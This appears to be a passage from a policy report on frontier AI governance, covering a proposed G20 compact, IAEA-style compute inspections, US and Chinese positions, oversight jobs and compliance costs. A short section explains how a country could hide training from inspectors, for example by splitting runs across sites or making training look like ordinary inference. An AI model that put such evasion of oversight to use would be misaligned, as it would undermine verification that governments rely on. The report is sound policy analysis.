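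Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies discuss prices or release dates under the pretext of safety. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it doesn't bind courts or stop subscribers from suing. It is probably enough for sharing test methods. A cap on capability would be legally safest if Congress set it, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

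### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on common safeguards. On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

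- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. None of the four guardrails sets a level of capability at which developers must stop, so the compact resembles international disclosure and evaluation duties more than it resembles OpenAI's limits. That should make it easier to sign. But G20 declarations have no legal force, and a country could endorse all four guardrails without changing much.

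Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids passing rules that might soon conflict with an international standard, but it also means Britain would ask other countries to accept duties it hasn't yet written into its own law.

### What international inspectors could count

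The usual model for a stricter arrangement is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar body for superintelligence. In June 2026, the company joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

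AI inspectors could start with chips. A few factories make almost all of the most advanced ones, so an agency could record each chip's serial number and check that the chip is where its owner says it is. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use. For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

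Inspectors would have more trouble telling what the chips were doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which from outside can look like answering customers' queries. A country could also divide a training run among several sites or keep it small, and Anthropic's figures show that a frontier model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Counting chips also wouldn't reveal better algorithms or stolen weights. Unlike plutonium, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original untouched.

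Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed its secret weapons programme. Governments later gave inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. An AI agency would need comparable powers from the start, and it would have to inspect software as well as buildings. Both sides of an agreement would fear that inspectors might pass commercial or military secrets to their rivals.

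OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An inspectorate that watched only the largest data centres would need far fewer powers, and could reasonably aim to delay a secret project or make it more expensive.

### The American and Chinese positions

The US government prefers voluntary commitments. The September White House accord would let companies hire their own auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad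 elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A government with that policy is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres.

China has been more willing to propose international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. But China's support for a cooperation body doesn't show that it would accept inspections or a cap on its own models. In October it also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though most of the field would remain freely exportable, AsiaOne reported.

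Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, describes Burnham's difficulty in reconciling American reservations with Chinese ambitions on a very tight timetable. Each country also has a reason to wait. If the United States believes it is ahead, it would expect to lose more from equal limits, while China may suspect that the leading country wants limits in order to keep its lead. An agreement on reporting incidents would avoid most of this dispute, because neither country would have to give up any capability.

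### Whether limits favour leaders or cheats

The same suspicion applies to companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei may be sincere, but he could also gain from a slowdown.

How much a limit helps the leading developer depends on its form. A fixed ceiling makes the leader stop while its rivals catch up, whereas a speed limit that lets every developer improve by the same amount each year keeps the leader ahead. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's legislative principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, much like California's proposed cap. A fixed ceiling could still help the largest companies if smaller ones couldn't afford the safeguards needed to go past it.

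A limit can also make cheating more tempting over time. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. A developer that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then improve very quickly. Suppose a year of unused discoveries raises the payoff table's profit for racing against a slow rival from $8 billion to $12 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine needed to deter cheating would rise from just over $4 billion to just over $12 billion. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict progress in training methods as well, but research ideas would be far harder for inspectors to count than chips.

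## Does building oversight create jobs?

Building oversight institutions would certainly create some jobs, because international inspectors, licensed evaluators and state regulators would all need staff. Those are gross jobs, whereas net jobs are the change in total employment after subtracting the jobs people left to become auditors and the jobs lost to the cost of the audits. Nearly all claims about AI oversight and employment concern gross jobs, though a listener could easily take them for net ones.

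### Four versions of the claim

The simplest argument that oversight creates jobs is that checking AI takes people. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes this argument in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan to support companies that check other firms' AI systems. According to the roadmap, the country's AI assurance sector employs about 12,500 people and "could provide many more jobs in the future". (Assurance is the British term for tools and services that measure and report how trustworthy an AI system is.) In the United States, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in their Fortune article *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect the FRONTIER Act to turn independent verification into a separate field that attracts engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors. They don't estimate the number of jobs or promise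 that total employment would rise. Both have a stake in the idea, since Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, and Gillian Hadfield developed the theory of regulatory markets.

Another version of the argument is that a country that starts early could export its auditing services. DSIT expects certification against global standards to help British firms do so. The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* gave a figure for this in July 2024, before the roadmap existed.

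Some supporters expect most of the benefit to come from wider use of AI. Jam Kraprayoon, who wrote the foundation's paper, sums up the mechanism as "Assurance leads to trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation." Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They compare assurance with cybersecurity, which they say continues to create jobs across Britain.

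Trade unions make the fourth version of the claim, which is that rules can protect existing jobs. In 2023 the Teamsters, an American union that represents truck drivers, backed a California bill that would have required a trained human operator in every heavy autonomous truck. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill the next year.

The last two versions conflict. If audits persuade a bank to trust an AI system, the bank may use it to replace call-centre staff, which the unions want to prevent. A government can't simply add the jobs from wider adoption to the jobs saved by slower adoption.

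### The British count

Britain has the most detailed figures, which the consultancy Frontier Economics produced for the government and DSIT published in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Frontier counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the country. Only 84 specialise in it, while 225 are AI developers, 182 have other main lines of business, and 33 do the work in-house. The 524 firms together employed an estimated 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they spent on goods and services from other firms.

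The specialists and the AI developers employ 96 per cent of these workers. The other 215 firms employ about 500 people, or two or three each, so the count for those firms presumably covers only the estimated share of their staff who work on assurance. A modest error in that estimate would change the total. Frontier also left out universities and nonprofits because they don't sell commercial services, so the figures would not include a British equivalent of METR.

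Much of this work isn't independent oversight. Developers are the largest group of suppliers, and DSIT says they have an advantage because they can see how their own models were made. The market includes training courses and advice on company procedures as well as tests. No British law required anyone to buy an AI audit as the market grew. The government paid Frontier £159,725 for work on AI assurance, apparently this study, between November 2023 and March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023), before the EU's AI Act came into force. The figures therefore show what companies were already buying and are poor evidence of how many jobs an oversight law would add.

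The market seems to be growing. A government study in 2023 found 17 specialised firms, and Frontier later found 84, though some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. There has been no new count since. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* still used the 2024 figures.

### Two forecasts for 2035

Frontier Economics forecasts that the UK's AI assurance market will grow from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in the 11 years to 2035. This assumes growth of about 18.5 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the previous five years. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the consultancy's summary, says the market could grow this much even if many obstacles remain, such as buyers' inability to judge what they are buying. But five years is a short record for an 11-year forecast, and young industries often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing.

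The roadmap's larger figure, £18.8 billion, would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. DSIT says the market could reach it if the country removes the barriers to AI adoption, but gives no calculation, and the figure doesn't appear in Frontier's summary. Ministers also described it inconsistently, as a minimum in the roadmap's foreword ("over £18.8 billion") and as a maximum in the same day's ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) ("as much as £18.8 billion").

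The Social Market Foundation's £18 billion is yearly revenue in 2030, which is not what this forecast measures, so it doesn't independently support the forecast. The £18 billion assumes that British firms will win 8.5 per cent of a $276 billion world market, about the same share as they hold in cybersecurity. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) traces the $276 billion to a market study that put the whole world market at $1.63 billion in 2023. To reach $276 billion by 2030, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. The market study's 2023 world figure is also barely larger than Frontier's figure for Britain alone, so the two studies can't be counting the same activities.

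None of these forecasts is a forecast of jobs. To get one, a reader has to assume how much each worker will produce. In 2024 the figure was

£1.01 billion ÷ 12,572 = about £80,300 per worker

If output per worker stays at that level, the two forecasts imply about 81,000 and 234,000 jobs in 2035. But it seldom stays constant in a fast-growing technical industry. In the wider AI sector, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, employment rose from 50,040 to 86,139 between 2022 and 2024, while value added rose from £3.7 billion to £11.8 billion. Value added per worker therefore rose from about £74,000 to £137,000. The number of firms in the study also jumped, so some of this increase may reflect which firms were counted.

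| Value added in 2035 | Jobs at £80,300 per worker | Jobs at £137,000 per worker |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion (past growth continues) | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| £18.8 billion (barriers fall) | 234,000 | 137,000 |

Assurance firms would reach the higher productivity by 2035 if output per worker rose by only 5 per cent a year. With faster automation, the number of jobs could be much lower still.

Cybersecurity offers a check on these totals. In an earlier report that also predicted a new assurance industry, the UK government put the cybersecurity industry at 43,000 full-time workers and nearly £4 billion in 2019. AI assurance would employ almost twice as many people on the trend forecast with constant productivity, and more than five times as many on the larger forecast. The larger forecast could be right, because AI may spread to more kinds of work than computer networks did, but anyone claiming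 234,000 jobs should explain why checking AI would take so many more people than defending the country's computers did.

### How few people frontier oversight needs

The British specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. A typical job might be checking whether a bank's lending model treats applicants fairly. This work is useful but has little to do with testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

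Frontier oversight covers far fewer systems. An article from the English accountants' institute, ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance*, points out that not many frontier models will be in operation, at least at first. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain about five companies. In their study of nine industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, assume that a difficult evaluation could take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. With five developers, four threats and a separate team for each combination, that comes to

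5 × 4 × 12 = 240 auditors

Adding managers, lawyers and people who audit paperwork might double or triple the number. Even 720 people would be less than 6 per cent of the British assurance workforce, and they would oversee the main developers of a much larger country.

Stein and colleagues arrived at a similar scale for the public sector using a different method. They took the number of auditing staff American agencies employ to oversee industries such as nuclear power and medical software, and scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year. For example, an agency with 2,000 auditors for a $100 billion industry would count as 500. They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditors if it carried out the most critical tests itself.

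They call this a rough first estimate and note that demand for audits may not follow the size of the industry. This problem has become more serious as AI revenue has grown. If the industry were ten times as large, the same method would give an estimate of thousands of auditors, even if the number of developers and dangerous models had not changed. It would be better to base hiring on the number of models and the tests each one needs. On either basis, frontier oversight would employ few people, so job creation is a poor main reason for a government to build it.

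### From 1,000 posts to net jobs

In an invented example, a new law leads to the hiring of 1,000 auditors. Of these, 150 had no job before and 850 left other jobs, perhaps at cybersecurity or accountancy firms. Their old employers now have 850 vacancies. Some fill them by hiring people from other jobs, which creates new vacancies elsewhere. Each chain of vacancies ends when an employer hires someone who was out of work or leaves the post empty. If 250 chains end with such a hire and 600 with an empty post, employment has risen by 400 so far (150 plus 250).

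The AI developers pay for the auditors, who cost £120,000 each a year including equipment and overheads, or £120 million in total. They recover half of this by employing 300 fewer engineers at £200,000 each. They recover the rest by raising prices, so their customers have £60 million less to spend on other things, and the businesses that lose those sales cut 250 jobs. Most of the 550 people affected find other work, but 250 don't.

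| Step | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Auditors who had been out of work | +150 |
| People out of work who fill the vacated posts | +250 |
| People left without work by cuts elsewhere | −250 |
| Net jobs | +150 |

The law's supporters could truthfully announce 1,000 new jobs, although only 150 more people have work. Counting jobs at the shops and restaurants where auditors spend their salaries wouldn't change the net gain much, because most of the auditors already had salaries to spend, and the developers' customers now spend less.

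Paying the auditors from taxes gives a similar result, since taxpayers have less to spend. If developers pay out of profits they would have sent to foreign shareholders, fewer domestic jobs disappear. The state of the labour market matters more than where the money comes from. When employers are short of staff, most of the 400 people would soon have found work without the law, and so would the 250 who lost out, which brings the net figure close to zero. In a severe recession, employers can easily fill vacancies with people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, so the net figure could be much closer to 1,000.

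### Why official appraisals count labour as a cost

Government economists in Britain and the United States normally count wages as a cost when they assess a regulation. An engineer who spends a year checking a model can't spend that year designing a heart monitor, so society loses that other work. The wage is a reasonable measure of the loss because it is roughly what another employer would have paid for the same year. If two audits catch the same faults and one needs half the staff, the smaller one is better, even though it creates fewer jobs.

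Unemployment changes the calculation because a person with no other job gives up less by taking this one. If 1,000 auditors earn £70,000 each and would all have earned the same elsewhere, their labour costs society £70 million a year. Suppose instead that 500 would have been unemployed, and that they value their time at home at £15,000 a year. The cost falls to

500 × £70,000 + 500 × £15,000 = £42.5 million

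The lawyers Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in 2012 that American agencies should also count the harm to workers who lose their jobs because of a regulation, since long unemployment can lower earnings for years. This is a good objection to appraisals that assume everyone who loses a job easily finds another. But it also means that an agency that counts the benefit of hiring unemployed people must also count the harm to those it puts out of work.

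The usual assumption of full employment fits technical jobs in AI oversight well, because people who can test frontier models rarely lack job offers. It may fit governance auditing less well. DSIT found that governance auditors, who examine how a company manages AI, need more leadership and strategic skill, while technical auditors need deep knowledge of the systems. If AI put many compliance officers and accountants out of work, some could retrain as governance auditors at little cost to the rest of the economy.

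### What earlier regulation did to employment

Environmental rules provide the best evidence, since economists have studied their effect on jobs for decades. Richard Morgenstern, William Pizer and Jhih-Shyang Shih published a study in 2002 of four heavily polluting American industries: paper, plastics, oil refining and steel. They used data from individual plants between 1979 and 1991 to estimate how spending on pollution control changed the plants' costs and their use of labour. They separated three effects of an extra $1 million of spending (in 1987 dollars):

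- Plants needed more workers and materials to make the same product, which added about 2.4 jobs.
- Pollution control used more labour than ordinary production, which added about 2.7.
- Higher prices reduced sales, which removed about 3.6.

The total is a gain of 1.5 jobs, with a standard error of 2.2. The true effect could plausibly have ranged from a loss of three jobs to a gain of six, so the study found no clear effect. The study counted only jobs in the regulated industries, so it left out the jobs that new environmental staff had left elsewhere and jobs at the firms that made the filters.

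The second effect may be stronger for AI, because developers spend so much on chips and electricity that moving money into audits would shift spending towards paying people. The third effect depends on whether customers can switch to a developer that doesn't have to pay for audits. Developers would lose fewer sales under a rule that covers every seller in a market than under one that covers only companies in one state.

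Rules that apply only in some places also cause jobs to move. Michael Greenstone, one of the economists behind the Gujarat experiment, estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, compared with counties under looser ones. That number is large partly because the comparison counts jobs that move between the two groups twice. If a factory with 100 workers moves from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap between the two counties grows by 200 jobs, though the country has lost none. Estimates of how many jobs California's AI laws will drive away could easily contain the same error.

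Some workers can also suffer serious losses even when the total number of jobs is stable. In a 2013 study, W. Reed Walker followed individual workers through the 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act, comparing those in newly regulated plants with those in other industries and counties, before and after the rules changed. The average worker in a regulated sector lost earnings equal in total to 20 per cent of what they had earned before the change. Almost all of that loss fell on people who left their employer. Walker judged these costs small beside the estimated benefits of cleaner air. Engineers at AI developers would probably find new jobs more easily than steelworkers did, but customer-service workers may not if they lose their jobs because certification has made an AI system acceptable to employers.

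The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer parallel, because it made American companies test their financial controls and hire auditors to check the results. It created a new body to oversee auditors, which grew to around 800 staff, and a lot of work for accountants, much of it temporary. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 companies about the first year of testing controls and found an average cost of $4.36 million, mostly for staff, consultants and auditors. In its survey for 2006, two years later, the average was about $2.9 million. The surveys covered different companies and had no comparison group, but the decline makes sense because documenting controls for the first time takes longer than updating the documents. AI developers may likewise need many more people in the first year of audits than in the third.

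Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic (2023) measured compliance work more broadly. They combined records of the occupations in American workplaces with descriptions of the tasks each occupation involves, and estimated the share of companies' wage bills spent on complying with regulation from 2002 to 2014. The share averaged 1.34 per cent and rose over the period. This is solid evidence that regulation makes companies employ people on compliance. But the study doesn't measure what those people would otherwise have done, so it can't show whether they would have been unemployed or doing something more productive.

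In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals predicted that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, would require at least 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. By 2019 the association estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. The number of new jobs was smaller, because one officer can serve several organisations and an existing employee can take on the role alongside other duties.

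In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that investment in technology start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. They roughly estimated the resulting loss at between about 3,600 and 29,800 jobs a year at young European companies. The range is wide because they had to guess how many jobs each lost dollar would have supported. Some of the people who would have held those jobs surely found work elsewhere. Subtracting this estimate from the 500,000 would not give a net effect, because the 500,000 is a count of registrations and the estimate is of jobs that start-ups never created.

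### Trust and exports

The case for large net gains therefore rests on effects outside the auditing firms, such as greater trust in AI, for which the evidence is thin. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44 per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. That suggests a market for advice, but managers who call uncertainty a problem might not buy more AI once an auditor removes it. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), a study of possible British regulation, found that greater consumer trust could offset some of the costs, but called this finding indicative because there was so little evidence. It also estimated that both options it examined would reduce the AI industry's revenue, with a central AI regulator costing £3 billion more than changes to existing regulators' rules between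 2023 and 2032.

Employment in the country doesn't necessarily fall when AI companies earn less, or rise when more organizations adopt AI. A hospital that trusts its diagnostic software might treat more patients with the same staff, or the same number of patients with fewer staff. Wider adoption could still make the country richer, which is a better argument for assurance than the number of people assurance employs.

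Exports are more likely to create net jobs in one country, because a foreign client brings in money that would have gone elsewhere. But if the exporting country already has full employment, its new auditors come from other industries. Some of its gain is also a loss to auditors abroad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* points out that the founding leaders of the auditors' international association all come from the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada. Countries that only buy audits would pay for jobs in places such as London, where between 47 and 69 per cent of British suppliers are based.

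Audits of frontier AI models would be particularly hard to export. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in British defence and security and found that classified data makes it hard to hire outsiders, even domestic ones. A government that treats model weights as a national secret is unlikely to let a foreign firm inspect them.

### Scarce experts

A law can create evaluator posts faster than people can learn to do the work. British assurance firms told DSIT that attracting and keeping skilled staff is a struggle, especially for smaller firms. The firms mostly train auditors themselves because existing courses are expensive or not practical enough. According to techUK, the profession still had no agreed set of skills, clear career path or professional body in September 2026. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a survey of the wider field in which only 37 per cent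 of people who called themselves algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit.

While skills are this scarce, extra demand mostly raises pay and moves people between jobs. Freedman and Hadfield argue that talent isn't lacking, because METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. If they are right, the FRONTIER Act could start working quickly, but it would give the new work to people who already have jobs, which weakens the case that it would increase employment.

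They also want safety expertise to move out of the AI companies over time. Moving an expert from a developer to an evaluator creates no net job, but it may be worthwhile because an outside evaluator can publish findings that an employee would have had to keep quiet. But the expert may have been fixing faults at the developer and will now only report them. If evaluators all recruited from developers' safety teams at once, the models would get worse even though audits improved.

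Higher pay should attract more trainees within a few years. Karner and colleagues suggest training schemes and certification for assurance providers, and DSIT is supporting work towards a professional qualification. Governments could avoid some of the competition for staff by introducing audit duties in stages, so that hiring doesn't grow faster than training.

### Auditors that are software

AI can do a growing part of the auditing too. When Anthropic looked for incidents in its records this year, Claude reviewed about 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes per transcript and 1,600 working hours a year, the same review would have taken about 480 people a full year. No company would have hired that many people to read transcripts, so the automation made a new search possible rather than replacing 480 workers.

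For ordinary audits, the effect on jobs is less favourable. Checking that test records match release dates, or that a report contains every required section, is routine work that trainee accountants now do in other industries. An audit firm could give this work to an AI system and keep a few senior people to investigate what the system finds. Technical tools are already one of the two main product groups on the British market, and a company can sell the same tool to 50 clients without hiring 50 teams. Even if the market's value grows as rapidly as forecast, its workforce could therefore grow slowly.

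Audit firms would still need some people, because an AI auditor might share a blind spot with the model it examines, and somebody has to answer to a court for the audit's conclusion. But this only requires enough experts to check the software properly, which could be far fewer people than the market's revenue suggests.

### Rules that require a human in the loop

Lawmakers can also require a person to take part in an AI system's decisions. For example, the EU's AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Such a rule directly creates or preserves work, and the amount depends on how carefully people do it. If an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about 3,300 hours a day, which requires roughly 480 people working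 seven-hour days. At ten seconds per decision, about 40 people are enough.

If a rule requires human review but sets no minimum time, an employer has every reason to allow only ten seconds per loan application. The rule then protects few jobs and provides little oversight, because nobody can assess an application that fast. Setting a minimum time would create more jobs, but customers would wait longer, and people who approve nearly everything they see tend to stop checking carefully. Reviewers are worth their wages where they catch errors that the system misses. Elsewhere, employing them mainly supports their incomes, which a government could do more cheaply by paying displaced workers directly or helping them retrain.

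The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such staffing rule for the businesses that use AI. They could protect existing jobs mainly by delaying a model that employers wanted to use in place of workers. If employers would cut 12,000 jobs after a model's release, a three-month delay would preserve a total of 3,000 years of work before the cuts went ahead. It would also postpone any jobs that the model would have created. Workers could use the time to look for other jobs, but an agency that blocked a model to protect jobs would be using a safety power to run employment policy, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

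## Compliance costs, competition and innovation

Taxpayers or developers fund the oversight agency, developers pay for their own tests and audits, and customers bear part of the cost through higher prices or delayed products. The effect on competition depends less on the total cost than on whether small companies have to pay nearly as much as large ones.

### Public budgets

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the AI commission in California's failed ballot initiative would have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on commissioners, technical experts, investigations and audits. It also expected some extra work for the courts and the state's Department of Justice. Companies would have paid registration fees and penalties on top of the yearly charge on their Californian revenue. At its full rate of 0.5 per cent, that charge would raise $50 million from $10 billion of revenue.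 The state could have lent the commission up to $10 million to get started.

The office was less sure about state and local tax revenue, which would have changed if companies had moved research or investment in response to the initiative. It called this effect uncertain and gave no figure. If 500 engineers who each pay $45,000 a year in state income tax left California, the state would lose $22.5 million a year, which might be as much as the commission's budget. The initiative also gave companies a reason to leave, because it covered only those doing substantial AI research and development in the state. New York's RAISE Act covers any large developer whose models operate there, so a company can't avoid it by moving staff elsewhere.

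The federal testing centre, CAISI, is smaller than the Californian commission would probably have been. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, put the current figure at $11.0 million and the request for 2027 at $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's own budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Congress had not decided by 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill (2026) was still a draft.

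FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* allocates $2,498 million and 6,929 full-time posts to the agency's human drugs programme. That is somewhat more than the $2.1 billion Kornbluh uses in her comparison, and about 227 times CAISI's budget. The ratio exaggerates the shortfall, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and CAISI would examine a few dozen models at most. The drugs programme spends about $360,000 per post. At that rate, CAISI's $11 million would pay for 31 people and $28 million would pay for 78, while the 240 evaluators in the previous section's estimate would cost $87 million. AI testers probably cost more than drug reviewers, and they also need computing time.

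Fees from drug companies supply $1,813 million, or 73 per cent, of the money for the FDA's drugs programme. *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress introduced these fees in 1992, with conditions meant to ensure that they added to public money rather than replacing it. Between 2021 and 2026, fees across the agency rose from $2.77 billion to $3.64 billion, while money from taxpayers rose only from $3.29 billion to $3.43 billion. An AI regulator could probably grow in the same way without much help from taxpayers. But Congress has to renew most of the medical fees every five years, which gives the industry a regular chance to bargain over how the agency works.

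### What compliance costs a company

The European Commission published the best-known estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act with its original proposal in 2021. Consultants led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, split each requirement into tasks and multiplied the hours each task would take by typical wages. The Commission concluded from their work that the supplier of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The consultants also found that a company with no quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

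The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used the same study to predict that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies objected that this treated a worst case as typical. The 17 per cent overhead behind the prediction applied only to companies that did none of the required work already, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. Their objection is sound, because an estimate for high-risk systems can't be applied to all European spending on AI.

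All these figures predate the act's rules for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating what OpenAI or Anthropic spends to comply. Estimates for American state laws are even rougher. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked several language models how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. These are the models' guesses about an early version of the bill and are not based on any company's accounts, but they suggest that one or two people could write and file the documents.

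Independent evaluation would cost much more than paperwork. Suppose each of the FRONTIER Act's five or so very large developers needs 48 evaluators (a fifth of the 240) and each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing. Evaluation would then cost each developer $24 million a year, which is less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue, since this tier covers only companies with annual revenue above $5 billion. The additional cost would be lower because developers already run many of the same tests for their own purposes. A delayed release could easily cost a developer more than the paperwork and evaluation combined.

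### The same bill for a small company and a large one

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, a little more than companies reported spending on average in their first year of testing financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
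|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

If complying with a rule costs two companies $5 million each, the one with $500 million in revenue pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the one with $50 billion. If both have a 10 per cent profit margin, the smaller company loses a tenth of its profit and the larger one loses a thousandth. The larger company might welcome the rule if it kept rivals out.

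Drug regulation has flat fees of this kind. In fiscal 2027 the FDA will charge $1,124,936 to review an application for a biosimilar (a near-copy of a biological medicine) that needs clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The listed fee is the same for a start-up and a multinational. A charge based on revenue, like the one in the Californian initiative, spreads the agency's costs more evenly, but each company still has to pay for its own compliance work.

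Thresholds deal with that problem by exempting small companies. Under SB 53, a developer with $20 million in revenue has only the light duties, so it avoids the compliance cost of 25 per cent of revenue shown in the table. The compute threshold also protects small companies, since few can afford to cross it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay for that can probably afford another $5 million for compliance, which would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of the run.

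Thresholds create a different problem for developers just above them. If a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue adds $400,000 of profit but triggers $5 million of compliance costs. The developer needs about $25 million of revenue above the threshold to recover those costs. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing the duties in, perhaps starting with the framework and adding audits at a higher revenue. The FRONTIER Act's two tiers do something similar.

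### What happened to apps and web suppliers under the GDPR

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is the most studied recent case of costly rules for digital companies. In 2022 the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. The economists used a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to create them to estimate the law's long-run effects. They estimated that it would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

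The drop in new apps matters more than the loss of existing ones, many of which hardly anyone used. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half of them give up, some apps that would have succeeded are never made. But the GDPR applied to practically everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes in Google's store at the time could account for part of the fall. The estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy.

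Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

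The app study is weak evidence about the effects of laws for frontier developers. The GDPR applied to one-person businesses, whereas SB 53's full duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. An app may cost a few thousand euros to make, so a modest legal bill can decide whether anyone makes it, but a bill that size is unlikely to stop a frontier model. The study is much better evidence of what would happen if lawmakers applied frontier duties to every company that builds a product on someone else's model.

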